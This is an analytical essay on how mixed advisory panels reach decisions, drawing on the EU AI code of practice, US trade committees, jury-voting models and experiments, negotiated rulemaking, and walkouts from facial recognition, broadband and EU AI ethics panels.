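| 2 May 2025 | The deadline for the final code passes. |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code. |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for providers take effect. |

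This procedure avoided some of the trade committees' failures. Participants saw a text within about two months and had several chances to change it, and consumer groups and authors could read the same published drafts as the companies. But the last stage was rushed. The code came out just over three weeks before the duties took effect, when the Commission had still not published its guidance on which companies counted as providers, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Some participants had therefore spent nine months discussing rules without being sure the rules would apply to them.

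#### The complaint about access

The Commission also invited the providers to separate workshops with the experts who led the working groups. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that this gave the companies an unfair advantage. They said that 15 American companies attended, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). According to the groups, civil society organisations, publishers and small firms in the other workshops could do little more than vote for questions with emojis on a website. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels.

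The reply does not really answer the complaint, because it does not say whether the separate workshops took place or what happened in them. The campaign groups' evidence is also limited, because they relied on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, and they exist to expose corporate influence. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) also called the process flawed. The council had taken part in the process, but its statement drew heavily on the campaign groups' report, so its support is only partly independent.

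The organisers had practical reasons to treat providers differently. In a two-hour meeting, 1,000 people would have about seven seconds each to speak, so the organisers had to choose among their questions. The experts also needed somewhere to ask the providers how they tested their models. But the experts could have held small workshops for authors and civil society groups as well, and sent all participants a summary of what the companies had argued.

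In June, Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious allegation. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process, including private meetings and an exclusive look at the latest text. They are critics of the companies and were writing an opinion article, so the allegation needs more support than they gave. If it is true, the Commission undid much of the benefit of its earlier openness, because other participants could not respond to changes they did not know about.

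#### What changed, and who signed

Companies pressed for a weaker text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

The third draft was weaker than the second in at least one important respect. It moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that makers of the most capable models had to assess to a list of risks for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament protested in a letter to the Commission in March 2025, quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that the Parliament had helped to write.

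The order of events fits the claim that lobbying weakened the code, but does not prove it. The experts may have concluded for themselves that discrimination did not meet the Act's definition of a systemic risk. They did not publish a reason for each change, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. A duty like the American one to explain departures from advice would be more useful here than in trade talks, because the experts had no bargaining position to protect.

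The final code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Authors and publishers had feared it would undercut copyright law. It includes five copyright measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. One commits companies to respect copyright owners' instructions when collecting material from the web.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approved the code in August 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

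Meta's refusal shows that it did not get everything it wanted, even with access to the separate workshops. The code could still have been mild, since a company may refuse a mild code if it expects the law alone to require even less.

### Who drafts, who staffs and who sets the agenda

Whoever writes the first draft has the most influence over the result, because everyone else has to argue for changes. The ITACs write their own reports at the end of a negotiation, and the manual gives Commerce and USTR no part in preparing them. This protects members from officials who want praise for the deal. But a report by industry members will start from the industry's concerns.

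Europe's use of independent drafters is better for contested rules because companies can supply facts and object to clauses without controlling the text. The drafters need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad objection, and enough time to read what they receive. A thousand participants can easily send 13 part-time experts more material than they can read, which leaves the drafters open to information capture. A page limit for each submission would help, as would a summary of the comments by staff who don't work for any participant.

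Staff therefore need the same scrutiny as members. The Commission hired consultancies to support the code's drafting, and in June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, alleging that these firms had conflicts of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported the allegation, which does not establish that the firms did anything wrong. Still, a consultant who decides which comments reach the drafters can affect the text more than most participants can. A government should ask such firms about their clients before hiring them, and should not let them summarise comments on rules that affect those clients.

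Using civil servants avoids most of these conflicts, but governments often assign too few. In 2001 the agencies had the equivalent of 15.6 full-time staff for the entire trade advisory system, or less than half a person per committee. These staff spent much of their time renewing charters and appointing members. Staff this busy have little time to check a company's figures or find someone who disputes them.

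Control of the agenda matters most to members whom officials would rather not hear from. The official who runs an ITAC schedules its meetings and prepares the agenda, in consultation with the committee's chair and USTR. That official must attend every meeting and can end one if he thinks the public interest requires it. By law, the policy and technical committees meet only when officials call them. The full labour committee did not meet between 1994 and 2002, although a smaller steering group did. None of the labour members who answered GAO's survey was satisfied with the attention the government paid to their issues.

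The President's committee has more protection, because two-thirds of its members can call a meeting themselves. A minority on a mixed panel would struggle to reach that threshold. If a quarter of the members could add an item to the agenda and require officials to provide the relevant papers, a few union or consumer representatives could raise a subject that both the companies and the government would rather avoid. They might sometimes waste an hour of the panel's time, but officials could limit this by allowing each member to support only one such request per meeting.

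## Choosing between consensus, votes and minority reports

A panel needs a rule for turning its members' opinions into advice. It can wait until nobody objects, take a vote, or publish the majority's advice along with the dissenters' reasons. Members know the rule from the start, so it also affects what they say in discussion and write in the draft.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

If each of 12 members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all 12 accept it is 28% (0.9^12), and the chance that at least ten do is 89%. In a larger panel, unanimity becomes very unlikely, but broad agreement does not.

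| Members | Chance that all accept | Chance that at least five in six accept | Individual acceptance rate needed for an even chance of unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| 25 | 7% | 90% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 94% | 99% |

Real panels agree much more often than this. The American trade committees can have up to 50 members, yet the digital and services committees both reported a consensus in 2018. One reason is that members' opinions are not independent, because companies in the same industry tend to like the same text. If the 12 members formed three groups of four whose members always agreed with each other, the chance of unanimity would be 73%.

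The other reason is that drafters weaken the text until nobody objects. Suppose 12 plant owners are advising on a deadline for reporting accidents. The most willing owner would accept a deadline of at least five days, the next at least ten, and so on in steps of five up to the most reluctant, who insists on at least 60. The shortest deadline they can recommend is 60 days if all 12 must agree, 50 days if ten must agree, and 35 days if seven must agree.

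If a residents' representative who will accept no more than 30 days joins the panel, no number satisfies everyone. The panel may then recommend that plants report accidents "as soon as practicable". All 13 members can sign that, but the official still has the same question.

Requiring unanimity also favours members who like the existing rules. If plants currently have no deadline, an owner who doesn't want one only has to keep objecting. But a veto also protects members who are heavily outnumbered. One residents' representative among 12 owners would lose every vote, and might reasonably refuse to join a panel that decided by majority.

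### Why members may vote against their own evidence

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled a jury whose members each hold a different piece of evidence and vote without talking first. They found that a unanimity rule can give jurors good reason to vote against their own evidence, even if all of them only want the right verdict.

The same reasoning applies to a panel. Suppose 12 experts must decide whether a pesticide is unsafe, and can call it unsafe only if all 12 agree. Each has read a different study, and each study is right 80% of the time. Before anyone reads the studies, the pesticide is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The experts consider calling a safe pesticide unsafe as bad as failing to identify an unsafe one.

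An expert whose study suggests that the pesticide is safe can change the panel's decision only if the other 11 all vote "unsafe", because a single "safe" vote stops the panel from condemning the pesticide. If the others are voting honestly, 11 studies point to danger and only hers points to safety, so she should vote "unsafe" too. But if every expert reasoned this way and voted "unsafe" regardless of their study, the votes would reveal nothing about the pesticide. The model has a stable outcome between honest voting and always voting "unsafe", in which an expert with a reassuring study votes "unsafe" 81% of the time.

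| Rule and behaviour | Chance of condemning a safe pesticide | Chance of failing to condemn an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes honestly | Almost zero | 93% |
| Unanimity, experts vote strategically | 14% | 37% |
| Majority of seven, everyone votes honestly | 0.4% | 2% |

When the experts in this model vote strategically, a simple majority is far less likely than a unanimity rule to condemn a safe pesticide, even though requiring unanimity is supposed to prevent that error. Adding members does not help under unanimity. With 25 experts, the chance of condemning a safe pesticide rises slightly, to 15%, whereas a majority vote would almost always be right.

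Real panels talk before they decide, and this can change the result. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* shows that a straw poll can restore honesty among jurors who want similar things. They pool their evidence in the poll and then all vote for the verdict that evidence supports.

Panel members who want different outcomes may withhold information from each other. Mathis (2011) describes a model by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen in which unanimity does worse than other voting rules at getting members to share information before they vote. Suppose a member who strongly wants a pesticide banned knows of a study suggesting it is safe. Under unanimity, he needs the vote of even the most hesitant member, so he has a strong reason to hide the study. Under majority rule, he could mention it, lose a vote or two and still win.

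In the same model, members share more information when they are unsure of one another's preferences. Disclosing members' interests could therefore reduce sharing, although everyone usually knows what a company representative wants already. The model also assumes that nobody can check what members claim. Mathis extended it to members who can provide verifiable evidence, and a panel can move closer to that case by asking members for their studies as well as their opinions.

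Other theoretical work favours unanimity. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep collecting information before it decides. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, because a single careful member can prolong an inquiry that a majority of impatient members could otherwise end. Unanimity may therefore be useful when a panel still has to find the facts, but harmful when members already have them and would rather not share them.

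### What groups did in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the jury model with groups of three or six people. Each group had to guess whether it had been given the red jar or the blue jar. Seven of the ten balls in the red jar were red, and seven of the ten in the blue jar were blue. Each member drew one ball and kept its colour private. In the unanimity rounds, the group chose red only if everyone voted red.

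Many members voted against their own evidence. Those who had drawn a blue ball voted red about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The model predicts 31% and 65%, so it was close for groups of three but overestimated strategic voting in groups of six.

According to the model, groups facing the blue jar should wrongly choose red 14% of the time if they have three members and 19% if they have six. In the experiment, the larger groups made this mistake less often than the smaller ones, because more of their members voted honestly than the model predicted and one honest vote for blue was enough to prevent it. When the experimenters added a straw poll before the real vote, most members used it to reveal what they had drawn.

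*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) allowed much freer discussion. It compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups of nine, including some groups whose members all wanted the same thing and others whose members had conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different results, much as the theory predicts. When members could exchange typed messages before voting, most of the difference disappeared and the groups made better decisions under every rule. Members mostly wrote to the whole group and told the truth about their evidence.

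This is encouraging, but people in a laboratory have no employer who will read their messages, and they could talk for free. When later experiments charged members for communicating, the differences between the voting rules returned, because only groups that had to agree unanimously kept talking a lot. Panel members also have limited time, and the trade committees often had little left for discussion. A panel that cuts its discussion short should therefore expect its voting rule to matter more.

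Panels also bargain over who should bear the cost of a rule. Earlier experiments on majority rule found that communication strengthened whoever made the proposal, because the other members competed for a place in the winning coalition. *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) studied committees in which every member had to agree, and found that communication removed the inefficiencies that arose when members bargained in silence. Suppose a nine-member panel is dividing the cost of a shared safety laboratory among its members' companies. Five companies could agree to make the other four pay under majority rule, but unanimity would require a division that all nine could accept, and talking would help them find it.

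### Voting in turn and voting at once

Members of the FDA's drug committees used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the FDA began moving the committees to simultaneous votes, after which each member states and explains their vote for the record.

Voting in turn can make a panel look more united than its members' evidence justifies. Suppose again that each of 12 members has evidence that is right 80% of the time, and that each hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. If the first two members vote "yes", a third whose evidence says "no" should conclude that two pieces of evidence outweigh one, and vote "yes" as well. Every later member is in the same position, so once one side is two votes ahead, later votes add no information. The panel reaches the wrong answer about 6% of the time, usually by a lopsided margin. If all 12 voted at once, a majority would be wrong less than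 1% of the time, and the panel would tie less than 2% of the time.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied the votes of the FDA's committees. They found that members who voted later tended to follow earlier voters, sometimes against their own judgment.

Following an earlier speaker can be reasonable, since that speaker may have had better evidence. Drug committee members discuss a drug at length before voting, so they know much more about one another's reasons than the members in the example. A simple comparison of votes before and after 2007 would be misleading, because Congress tightened the rules on advisers' conflicts of interest in the same year.

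Even so, simultaneous voting takes almost no effort, and it may be more useful on an industry panel than on a drug committee. A small supplier that votes after its largest customer may agree out of respect for the customer's expertise, but it also has a commercial reason to agree. Members can write down their votes and main reasons before anyone reveals a vote, and then discuss the differences. They should then be free to change their votes, and the record should show both counts. An official could then see whether the discussion had changed members' minds or they had agreed from the beginning.

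### When the affected parties write the rule

US agencies sometimes use negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of agency officials and those affected by a rule, such as companies, unions and campaign groups, drafts the proposed rule by consensus. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 normally limits these committees to 25 members. It defines consensus as unanimous agreement among the interests represented, unless the committee chooses another definition. If the committee agrees on a text, the agency can publish it as a proposed rule for public comment.

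Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly with rules from the EPA. He found that the agency's negotiated rules took a little under three years on average, about as long as its other important rules. Opponents sued over six of the 12 negotiated rules he examined, but over only a quarter to a third of comparable conventional rules.

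Philip Harter, who had helped to develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed both findings in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations, such as time when the agency had set a rule aside. Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time by about a third. He also argued that simply counting lawsuits was misleading, because some challenges were minor and others concerned points on which the agency had departed from the agreement.

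In 1991 oil companies, environmental groups, states and others agreed on the outline of a rule for cleaner petrol. The EPA later added a requirement that favoured ethanol, and the oil industry persuaded a court to strike it down in 1995. An agreement among the parties cannot prevent a lawsuit if politicians or officials change the terms afterwards, so a lawsuit over a negotiated rule is not always good evidence that the negotiators failed to agree.

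Harter's objection about lawsuits is reasonable, but it does not show that the original claim was right. An agency that spends months negotiating wants to know whether anyone will sue, for any reason. Twelve rules are also too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, and agencies do not choose subjects for negotiation at random. They may pick subjects where they expect trouble or where they expect the parties to agree. The evidence does not support promising that negotiation will produce a rule faster or with fewer lawsuits.

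Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000) compared the views of participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and six conventional ones. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the resulting rule, and said they had learned more. People who have spent months on an agreement may be inclined to think well of it, and the survey could not show whether the public was better off. But learning from opponents is one reason to have a mixed panel, so the reported learning counts in favour of negotiation.

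A panel that only gives advice can get some of the same benefit without requiring unanimity. It can ask members to negotiate a joint text by a fixed date and then vote on any unsettled parts. Under the Act, a committee that fails to reach consensus may report the points on which its members did agree, and any member may attach further information or recommendations. The date must be firm, because members who expect an extension will save their concessions for later, and those who prefer the existing rules will be happy to wait.

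### How the trade committees record dissent

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's 2018 manual, the chair of each industry trade committee should seek consensus while ensuring that "dissenting or divergent views are fairly included" in formal advice. The manual's template for reports on finished trade agreements lets the committee label its opinion "consensus", "majority and minority", or "majority and additional". An additional opinion is presumably for members who accept the majority's conclusion but have other reasons for it or want to add a point.

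The template also lets a committee comment on separate chapters of an agreement and take "no position" on any of them. A committee can therefore support the chapter on services, divide over intellectual property and take no position on farming. That way, one dispute doesn't ruin the whole report, and negotiators can see which chapters members disagree on. But members often accept one chapter only because they like another, so a tally for each chapter could make a package that most of them want look unpopular.

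The 30-day deadline for these reports makes it hard to write a good dissent, although officials encourage committees to start before the 30 days begin. Members send their comments to the chair or the person drafting the report, and the draft should be complete or nearly complete before the committee meets to approve it. A member who learns at that meeting that she is in the minority may have only a few days to explain her disagreement.

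Committees sometimes approve their reports by conference call. Members outside the Commerce Department normally have to be alone in their offices with the door closed, and nobody may use a mobile phone. Members on the call must also avoid any substantive reference to specific treaty text that is not yet public. This keeps the text confidential, but members can hardly settle a disagreement about a clause without discussing its wording.

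The template does not define consensus or state how large a majority must be. It also leaves out the number of members on each side and their names. A "majority" opinion might therefore have the support of 26 of 50 members or 49 of them, a difference that matters to an official deciding how much weight to give it. A member who was absent or had no opinion could also count as part of a consensus by not objecting.

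### Whether to allow minority reports

European drug regulation has a clearer rule. The 2004 regulation governing the European Medicines Agency requires the agency's scientific committees to try to reach a consensus. If they cannot, the opinion consists of the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each, so the committee can still give an answer without hiding disagreement.

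The main benefit of a minority report is that members who disagree can explain why to the official without blocking the majority's recommendation. In the accident-reporting example, 10 of the 12 plant owners could recommend a deadline of 50 days. The other two could explain that their investigations depend on a laboratory that takes 55 days to return results. If that is true, the official might extend the deadline for plants that use the laboratory. If the panel had to be unanimous, the official would probably receive a recommendation of 60 days for every plant and never hear about the laboratory.

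A minority report also gives dissatisfied members an alternative to walking out. It can help courts and legislators, because it shows that the government knew about an objection when it made its decision.

The case against minority reports is that they make disagreement too easy. A company representative who can publish a dissent may stop looking for a compromise, particularly if her employer would welcome the dissent. Officials who have already made up their minds can quote whichever opinion agrees with them. If a panel always publishes several opinions, a busy minister also has little reason to read any of them.

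Minority reports can also favour members with more money. A large company can pay its lawyers to write a polished 80-page report, while a consumer representative writes two pages in their spare time. Readers may also give one dissenter as much weight as the 20 members who disagree, because each side has its own document. Companies that lose a vote could use a minority report to make a settled question look open.

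Panels can limit most of these problems with a few requirements. A minority report should be signed and short, perhaps no more than five pages. It should identify the sentence or recommendation that the dissenting members reject, and give their evidence and preferred wording. The main report should print the number and names of members on each side next to each recommendation, with abstentions listed separately. The panel's staff should help members find data and check figures if those members have no staff of their own.

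Dissenters should also circulate their draft before the final vote, so the majority can correct its own text or reply. The trade committees' 30-day limit leaves little time for this, but a panel advising on domestic rules could easily allow two weeks. Some members will use the time to gather support for a dissent they might otherwise have dropped, but that is worth accepting if the majority also has to answer the strongest objection to its advice.

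A panel that allows minority reports can still face pressure to weaken its text. If the chair badly wants unanimity, a member can demand concessions in return for not dissenting. Officials can reduce this pressure by saying at the outset that they prefer a precise recommendation with two named dissenters to a vague one that everyone has signed.

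## Why members walk out or disown the result

Members who disagree with a panel sometimes walk out or disown the result instead of writing a minority report. This happened on three technology panels between 2015 and 2019. Nine privacy groups walked out of American talks on facial recognition, the mayor of San José resigned from an American committee on broadband, and a German philosopher attacked the ethics guidelines he had helped to write for the European Union. Each time, organisers or industry members said the work was going well.

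### The facial recognition talks

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, opened these talks in February 2014. The talks had no fixed seats, and companies, trade associations, privacy groups and academics took part. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for businesses that use facial recognition software.

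The participants wrote the text themselves, and NTIA published their drafts. The hardest question was whether a business should need people's permission to identify them. In December 2014 the participants left the default rule open, according to Biometric Update's *NTIA stakeholders to discuss commercial facial recognition technology*, and then did not meet for six months. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reported that by June 2015 they had spent about 40 hours in 11 meetings.

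The participants met again on 11 June 2015 but made no progress on consent, and the privacy groups left early. Five days later, the nine groups withdrew from the talks. In a joint statement published by one of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they said the industry side had not accepted a single concrete case in which a company should need permission. They said it would not even agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

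Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, blamed the trade associations. He said they took a harder line than the companies they represented, most of which already asked customers before turning on facial recognition. Unlike a company, an association has no customers to lose if it misuses faces. However, The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can’t save you from corporate eyes* (2015) reported that, by Bedoya's account, Facebook and Microsoft had also rejected the groups' proposal. Companies that already ask permission may still oppose a rule requiring it, because the rule would stop them from changing their practice later.

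NTIA said it was disappointed and that the talks had made "good progress" with the privacy groups' help. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an e-commerce trade association, said participants were almost ready to start writing and that every standard under discussion would limit business in some way.

The remaining participants finished NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* in June 2016. It encourages companies to publish their policies, post notices where they use the technology, and let people control whether outside firms receive their facial data. It does not recommend that companies get permission before identifying someone, and it exempts security uses such as catching shoplifters. Four trade associations praised the result in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, while several of the groups that had left said it offered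 "no real protection for individuals".

Congress had still not filled the gap by 2020, when GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* repeated a 2013 suggestion that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy law. HSToday noted in its summary of GAO's findings that companies still did not have to follow any of the voluntary frameworks.

### The broadband committee

Ajit Pai, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), set up the 30-seat Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee in 2017. More than three-quarters of its members came from telecommunications companies or closely aligned interests, according to the resignation letter of Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San José (Liccardo, 2018). Liccardo was at first the only member from a city government. The FCC added two more after local government associations, members of Congress and another FCC committee complained, as reported in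 Route Fifty's *San José Mayor Quits FCC Broadband Group Citing ‘Predetermined, Industry-Favoring Outcome’* (2018).

The committee had to recommend ways to get broadband to more people, partly by writing model laws for states and cities. Companies wanted quick, cheap permission to put equipment on public property. Cities wanted to keep control of that property, and Liccardo also wanted companies to serve poor neighbourhoods in return.

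Working groups prepared the drafts and the full committee voted on them. Shireen Santosham, who represented Liccardo on two working groups, attended more than 80 meetings in a year and spent four to six hours a week on conference calls, in addition to her job as the city's chief innovation officer.

Liccardo objected to two drafts. A working group of more than 30 people, none from a city government, wrote a model state law that would have ended cities' control over when, how and whether to accept companies' applications. Another group had spent months on a model law for cities when, over the December holidays, an AT&T representative circulated a version with 800 changes. Members had one week to comment, according to Santosham, and reading the changes at five minutes each would have taken her about 67 hours.

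San Jose mayor Sam Liccardo resigned from the FCC's broadband advisory committee on 25 January 2018. AT&T replied that the committee worked by consensus and adopted nothing without broad support. FCC chairman Ajit Pai said that the committee and its working groups had included 101 participants "from a range of perspectives". Axios' *San Jose mayor quits FCC advisory committee* (2018) pointed out that resigning could help Liccardo, a Democrat running for re-election, though he denied that politics had influenced his decision.

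In March, Pai wrote to a member of Congress that at least a supermajority had approved each of January's final recommendations and that many had passed unanimously (FCC, 2018). The supermajority means little, because the industry and its allies held at least 23 of the 30 seats, enough for even a three-quarters majority on their own. The unanimous votes are better evidence for Pai, because they suggest that city members accepted part of the committee's work.

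In September 2018 the FCC limited the fees that cities could charge for small wireless equipment and set deadlines for their decisions on applications to install it. That was close to what the industry wanted, but the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had favoured removing local barriers all along and might have done the same without a committee.

### The European expert group on AI

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to slides by Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, it had 52 experts: 23 from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, include trade associations and put the industry total at 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics.

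EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that the Commission had originally planned to have fewer company representatives and more from civil society on the group. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only because one of its member unions gave up a seat. Breton (2022) explained in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* that the group also advised on policy and investment, so it needed companies of different types, sizes and sectors. This explains the large number of companies, but not the small number of unions and consumer groups.

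The group first had to write ethics guidelines for AI. It drafted in working groups, held a public consultation, and then met in February 2019 to seek "consensus in principle" on each chapter. Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an employee of the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

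Metzinger said the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The account of the threat is his own, but Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, separately said that the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE had made sure the term "red lines" was removed.

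Academics as well as industry members threatened to leave. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi said they would withdraw if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. The group cut the section to a footnote, which records that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

The Commission presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. They set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI and list "critical concerns" instead of red lines. Metzinger did not resign, but he published an article calling the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also called them the best document of their kind in the world. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy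 AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had helped him with some of the rejected drafting, so he was not a neutral observer.

By contrast, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), its director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called the result of the same process a breakthrough by a "very diverse" group that had worked hard to find consensus.

The Commission drew on five of the seven requirements when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and said the other two were too vague for a law. The Act, adopted in 2024, covers much of Metzinger's list. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires companies to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system, but it does not cover military weapons. Metzinger's complaint may have had little to do with these rules, since civil society groups such as Access Now had also called for red lines.

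### Four explanations for the splits

Each of the usual explanations fits some of these cases better than others.

| Explanation | Facial recognition talks | Broadband committee | European expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side had too few seats | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| The question had no middle position | Poor fit | Poor fit | Partial fit |
| Someone had a better alternative outside | Good fit | Partial fit | Partial fit |
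| One side controlled the drafting | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |

A shortage of seats matters most when members vote. Three city representatives could not outvote 23 people from the industry side. But the European group sought consensus, and two academics were enough to get most of a section removed from the guidelines. In the facial recognition talks, a tenth privacy group would not have helped, because the companies could block agreement by refusing.

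Most of the disputes had middle positions. Participants in the facial recognition talks, for example, could have exempted shops looking for known thieves and required permission only for identifying strangers in the street. Cities and companies could have settled on a fee between zero and what the cities wanted. The European argument over the label "non-negotiable" was hard to settle because the label either applies to a use of AI or does not. The list of banned uses was easier to negotiate, since some uses could be banned outright and others allowed with conditions, as the AI Act later did.

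Outside alternatives best explain the walkout from the facial recognition talks. Kaminski's *When the Default Is No Penalty* (2016) argues that NTIA struggled to get useful participation from industry because federal privacy law was weak. If the talks failed, companies could carry on as before. They might even see an agreement as the penalty, because it was the only thing likely to restrict them. Grant's *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) made the same complaint for the Consumer Federation of America, one of the nine groups that withdrew.

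The privacy groups also had alternatives. Illinois and Texas already required informed consent, so one in eight Americans had a legal right to it, according to The Intercept (2015). Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law. A group with limited staff could reasonably prefer to campaign for more such laws.

Liccardo's alternatives were worse. He urged other mayors to lobby Congress, but by his own count a House committee was considering 16 bills that would weaken cities' control. Both he and Metzinger could get press coverage, and Metzinger also hoped that the next Commission would set red lines. Metzinger may have stayed until the end partly because press coverage would be more useful to him after the guidelines came out.

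Control of the drafting fits the broadband committee well, but control of the last draft mattered most. City representatives had helped write the earlier text, and AT&T's changes still displaced months of work. In Europe, Metzinger helped write the red lines but could not keep them in the final text. In the facial recognition talks, both sides submitted texts from early on. A panel can therefore share the first draft fairly and still divide over who may change it at the end. If independent experts write the text, as they later did for the EU's AI code of practice, the argument shifts to who gets access to those experts.

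In all three cases the companies could accept failure, because without an agreement they faced no new restrictions. The members who left or complained had also failed to get what they wanted on the issue that mattered most to them. Because all three panels divided, they do not show how often panels in the same position avoid a split. NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps took place under the same weak federal law and still produced a code that some companies adopted, although two privacy groups refused to endorse it. The American trade committees often agree despite their large industry majorities, partly because unions can dissent through their own committee.

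### Whether the splits were a loss

The facial recognition walkout gave officials useful information. After 16 months of drafts on definitions and data storage, the joint statement identified consent as the issue the two sides could not agree on. A compromise text might have hidden that disagreement behind a phrase such as "appropriate choice".

But the walkout also left the industry to finish the code without opposition. How much this changed the text is unclear, because the companies had already refused a consent rule while the privacy groups were still taking part. The groups might have won smaller improvements, such as a firm requirement to post notices. They argued in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) that the weak result helped make the case for legislation. That was a reasonable hope, but Congress had still not acted four years later.

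Liccardo's resignation probably did more harm to the cities. The committee kept working, and the cities lost a member who had been vice chair of the group writing a model law for them. The public did learn from his letter who had rewritten the draft and how, which the committee's vote counts could not show. Pai could have used the letter to reopen the disputed law, but he did not address the complaint in his public reply.

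Metzinger's approach had the fewest drawbacks. The guidelines kept whatever he had got into them, and readers learned what the group had taken out. An academic can take this approach more easily than a consumer group, whose supporters may see its name on a document as an endorsement.

A split does the most harm when officials present the remaining members' work as an agreement between all sides. NTIA mostly avoided this by attributing the 2016 text on its website to "a group of stakeholders" and linking to statements from both the critics and the trade associations. An official who receives advice from the remaining members after such a split should treat it as the industry's proposal and ask the members who left for their own.

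### Early signs of a split

The three cases gave their organisers several warnings, some of them months ahead.

- **Complaints about membership come before the advice.** Local governments were already objecting to the broadband committee's make-up in August 2017, according to San Jose Inside (2018), five months before Liccardo resigned.
- **Nobody has settled how the group will decide.** Szoka, of the think tank TechFreedom, asked NTIA who would approve its privacy codes and how they would vote.
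- **The same question keeps coming back.** The facial recognition talks put off the consent rule in December 2014 and broke down over it in June 2015.
- **Each side works from its own text.** The American Civil Liberties Union and a biometrics trade association had both submitted their own principles by the summer of 2014, and both documents were still on the agenda page for the last meeting before the walkout.
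- **A large rewrite arrives late.** The 800 changes to the broadband draft came with a one-week deadline, after months of work.
- **Members threaten to leave or criticise the text in public.** Metzinger told an audience at the European Parliament in March 2019 that industry dominated the guidelines, about three weeks before the Commission presented them.

Panels that hold together may show some of these signs too, so the signs don't prove that a panel will fail. A chair who sees them should speak privately to the unhappy members and, above all, ask what they would need in the final text in order to sign it. If the other side has already ruled that out, more meetings on other subjects will only postpone the split.

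### What organisers tried

Adding two city members did not resolve the broadband committee's problems. Industry kept its majority, and the group writing the model state law had no city representative. Seats on the working groups, where members write the text, might have helped more than seats on the full committee.

Biometric Update reported that NetChoice encouraged the privacy groups to return after the first meeting without them. But NetChoice offered nothing new on consent, and the groups did not return. A year later, they said the final text showed they had been right to stay away.

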